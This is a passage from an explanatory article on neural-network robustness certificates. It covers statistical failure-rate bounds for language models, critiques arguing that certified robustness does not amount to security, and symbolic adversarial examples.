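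The method only needs the model's answers, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on how many prompts the distribution can produce. If 50 independently drawn prompts all lead to a failure, then by the same sample-size rule as for boxes, the failure rate over the whole distribution is at least 94.2% with 95% confidence. If none do, the rate is at most 5.8% with the same confidence.

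This is the closest existing equivalent of an adversarial region for a large language model, but it gives a failure rate for a distribution of prompts, not a proof about every prompt. The rate may be very different for the prompts people actually write. If another model judges the answers, its errors also affect the certificate.

### Do such guarantees matter for security?

Even if verifiers could handle networks of any size, how much their guarantees would protect anyone is debatable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. A certificate shows that the network's answer stays the same within some distance of an input, but not that the answer is right, so even an attacked image can have one.

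In the toy network, for example, the original input (0.5, 0.25) is classified correctly, and the answer can't change unless a coordinate moves by more than 0.25. The adversarial input (0.9, 0.8) stays misclassified under changes of up to 0.3, as long as both coordinates stay between 0 and 1. Someone who saw only these two distances would trust the adversarial input more. PARADE looks for inputs like this, which the network misclassifies along with everything around them.

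Another part of the objection is that an attacker can make changes the certificate doesn't cover. A guarantee for one way of measuring distance can be weak for another. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is certified for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in an image equally, the certificate covers only changes of up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009 per number, or about two brightness levels out of 256. A small rotation can change many pixels by much more than that and still look harmless to a person. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

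Cullen and colleagues also discuss two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but worry that calling it a guarantee will lead users to neglect other defences. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, who know their limits. They answer that people without that knowledge will eventually rely on these systems, so researchers should explain the limits now.

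The first reply seems right if the certificate states its limits. A proof that no pixel change below a certain size can alter a correct answer rules out a real class of attacks. Its value depends on whether attackers would use such changes, which the proof can't establish.

The objection affects symbolic adversarial examples differently, because they prove that a network fails, not that it is safe. A proved region of pixel changes still fools the network even if an attacker uses rotations instead. But an attacker or camera may never encounter the fault if, for example, the region contains only images that differ from a photograph by at most two brightness levels.
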